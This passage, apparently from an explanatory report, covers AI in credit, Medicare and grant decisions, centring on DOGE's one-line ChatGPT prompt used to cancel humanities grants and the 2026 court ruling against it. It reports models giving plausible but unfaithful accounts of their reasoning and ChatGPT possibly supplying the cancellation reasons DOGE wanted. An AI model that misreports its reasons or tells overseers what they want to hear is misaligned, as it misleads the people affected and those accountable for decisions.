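| Payment record | 30 | 10 | 22 | −12 |
| Time in current job | 30 | 12 | 11 | +1 |

By this method, the reason she did not pass is her payment record. She also fell well short on time in her job, 18 points below the maximum, but people who passed did no better on it.

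The calculation works if a model judges each factor and code adds the points. If the model gives a single verdict, the lender has only the model's account of its reasons, which may omit what influenced the decision, as the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues showed. A plausible but false reason wouldn't satisfy a rule that requires an accurate one.

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give applicants the specific reasons for an adverse credit decision. Under the circulars, a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too opaque to explain, or tick the nearest reason on a sample form when the real one is missing. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before citing it. Circulars only interpret the law, so withdrawing one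 doesn't remove the duty to give reasons. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which make no exception for AI.

### Public criteria in Medicare Advantage

Credit law lets lenders keep their full criteria private, but some American health insurers must publish theirs. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, covers many of its members through private plans called Medicare Advantage. A 2023 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, requires these plans to follow Medicare's own coverage criteria. Plans may add criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and they must base the additions on treatment guidelines or clinical literature and publish them with the evidence and reasoning.

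CMS explained in February 2024 how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help with coverage decisions but must still consider the individual patient's circumstances. For example, a prediction that similar patients leave a nursing home after 16 days isn't enough reason to stop paying for someone's care on day 17. The software also can't apply criteria that the plan hasn't published, or change the published ones over time. A doctor or other qualified health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI for 2026 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

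The ban on unpublished criteria is hard to apply to a language model. If a published criterion requires "significant" difficulty walking, and the model treats anyone who can manage 50 metres as failing it, the plan could say that the model only interpreted the word. A patient could reply that the 50-metre cut-off is an unpublished criterion. CMS was mainly concerned with software that predicts outcomes, and its explanation doesn't settle the dispute. But a plan that tests its model, finds such a cut-off and keeps using it without publishing it would have a weak defence.

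A plan that publishes its criteria must still give the patient the specific reasons for a refusal. She needs those reasons to know which criteria to dispute.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, pays for books, archives, exhibitions and research. Experts and a national council assess applications before the agency's chair decides. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE, the body behind the Veterans Affairs prompt, ran the cancellations. Grant holders and scholarly associations sued. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described in detail how DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel.

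President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 by how closely they related to these subjects. In March 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists with titles like "Craziest Grants". He used ChatGPT to find reasons to cancel grants that the staff had marked "N/A".

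Fox's prompt asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He pasted in a short description of each project from a spreadsheet. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never read the applications. As a rubric, the prompt has one undefined criterion, and the words "at all" set the lowest possible threshold for meeting it.

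| Project | Answer | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Yes | It shares cultural heritage |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city rules | Yes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | It recognises Chinese American veterans |
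| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have guessed that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and the model sometimes answered no. The undefined term and the low threshold could by themselves explain many of the odd answers.

Fox copied the answers into the lists he sent to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. McDonald testified that nobody had told him the answers came from ChatGPT and that he didn't think AI was a suitable tool for the task. The one-line reasons were still useful to him because he could see that some made no sense. He wrote to Fox that projects whose stated reason showed no link to DEI should keep their funding, but added that it was "your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation.

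DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. McMahon found that the government ended 1,057 grants solely because the review had linked them to DEI. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so 1,057 is not the number of grants that ChatGPT flagged.

The people who lost their grants learned none of this from the cancellation letters. The version McMahon reproduces says the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and the agency was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. It mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. DOGE wrote the letters and sent them under McDonald's name. The people restoring the Albany house could not have learned from the prompt alone what their project had to do with DEI. They would also have needed to see ChatGPT's answer and to reach someone with the power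 to overrule it.

The court didn't get the information easily either. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and they didn't include the criteria or mention keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ordered it to produce more, it handed over about 3,700 further documents. The additional documents affected the result. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had them, McMahon found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority, but in 2026 they won on that point.

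### What the ruling decides about AI

Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds and permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. The first ground, that no law gave DOGE power over the grants, has nothing to do with AI and would have applied even if Fox had read every application himself.

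She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, in two ways. It had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration, a finding that again didn't depend on AI. It had also cancelled grants because it thought they expressed views favourable to DEI. ChatGPT's answers were a large part of the evidence for this second violation, but a person who applied the same criterion for the same purpose would also have violated the Constitution.

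The third ground was equal protection, which restricts the government's use of race, religion, sex and similar traits. Fox's keyword list was itself evidence of such use, and ChatGPT added hundreds of examples. One was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans during Reconstruction. ChatGPT classed it as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race". He also testified that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT's understanding of DEI from discriminating by race.

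The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was attributable to ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government couldn't name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant. She held that when a government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The principle would matter to any public body that blames its supplier's model for a discriminatory refusal.

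The ruling doesn't forbid agencies to use language models or require them to publish their prompts. McMahon also didn't decide the claim most relevant to rubrics, the plaintiffs' argument that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act because nobody had considered the grants individually. This was partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear such claims about grants. So she didn't rule on whether an agency acts unlawfully merely by relying on a one-line prompt with an undefined term. Other courts don't have to follow a district court's decision, and a higher court could reverse it.

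### What applicants could do with the criteria

The most obvious drawback of publishing criteria in advance is that applicants can tailor their claims. Some tailoring is helpful, since someone who knows that she needs six payslips will send six. It does harm when people change their story but their circumstances haven't changed. How easy that is depends on the evidence a criterion requires. An applicant needs false payslips or a cooperative employer to fake a 15% fall in pay, but to fake a lack of "reasonable alternative support" she may only have to repeat the phrase in her letter and not mention a sister who could support her. The council can ask for bank statements, which would be a better safeguard than hiding the wording.

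Even when a rubric is secret, solicitors and advice charities see many decisions and can work out what succeeds, so people who apply without help are the most likely to remain unaware of the criteria.

A published cut-off may attract claims just above it, and the council can check for this. Suppose that in the year before publication, 40 applicants had falls in pay of 13% to 15%, and 38 had falls of 15% to 17%. The next year, the numbers are 18 and 71. People who knew they would fail the criterion may have stopped applying, which could explain the drop in the lower group but not why the higher group nearly doubled. More eligible people may have heard about the scheme, or some may have arranged to work fewer hours to qualify. The council would have reason to look more closely at those 71 files.

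A council that uses an AI agent to decide applications can publish the rubric's criteria, points, cut-offs and required evidence while withholding its fraud checks and the cases it uses to test the agent. Exam boards similarly publish the syllabus but keep next year's questions secret. If the supplier knew the test cases, it could adjust the prompt until the agent passed them, without improving the agent's other decisions. Applicants who saw the cases could copy the letters that succeeded. The council can still publish the test results for each group and explain how it ran the tests. Because the public can't check whether secret cases were fair, an independent auditor or regulator should see them, and the council can release old ones once it has replaced them.

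Firms also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice didn't accept this as an automatic reason to refuse an explanation. A company that claims secrecy must submit the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this review as private, so the applicant may not see everything.

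Secrecy is easier to justify for a supplier's code than for a council's rubric, which is a policy on spending public money. Explaining one refusal also reveals little about how the software works. A supplier might still claim that the prompt is its property, especially if its staff wrote it from the council's policy. The council can prevent this dispute by stating in the contract that it owns the rubric and may publish it, and that auditors, regulators and courts may see the full prompt.
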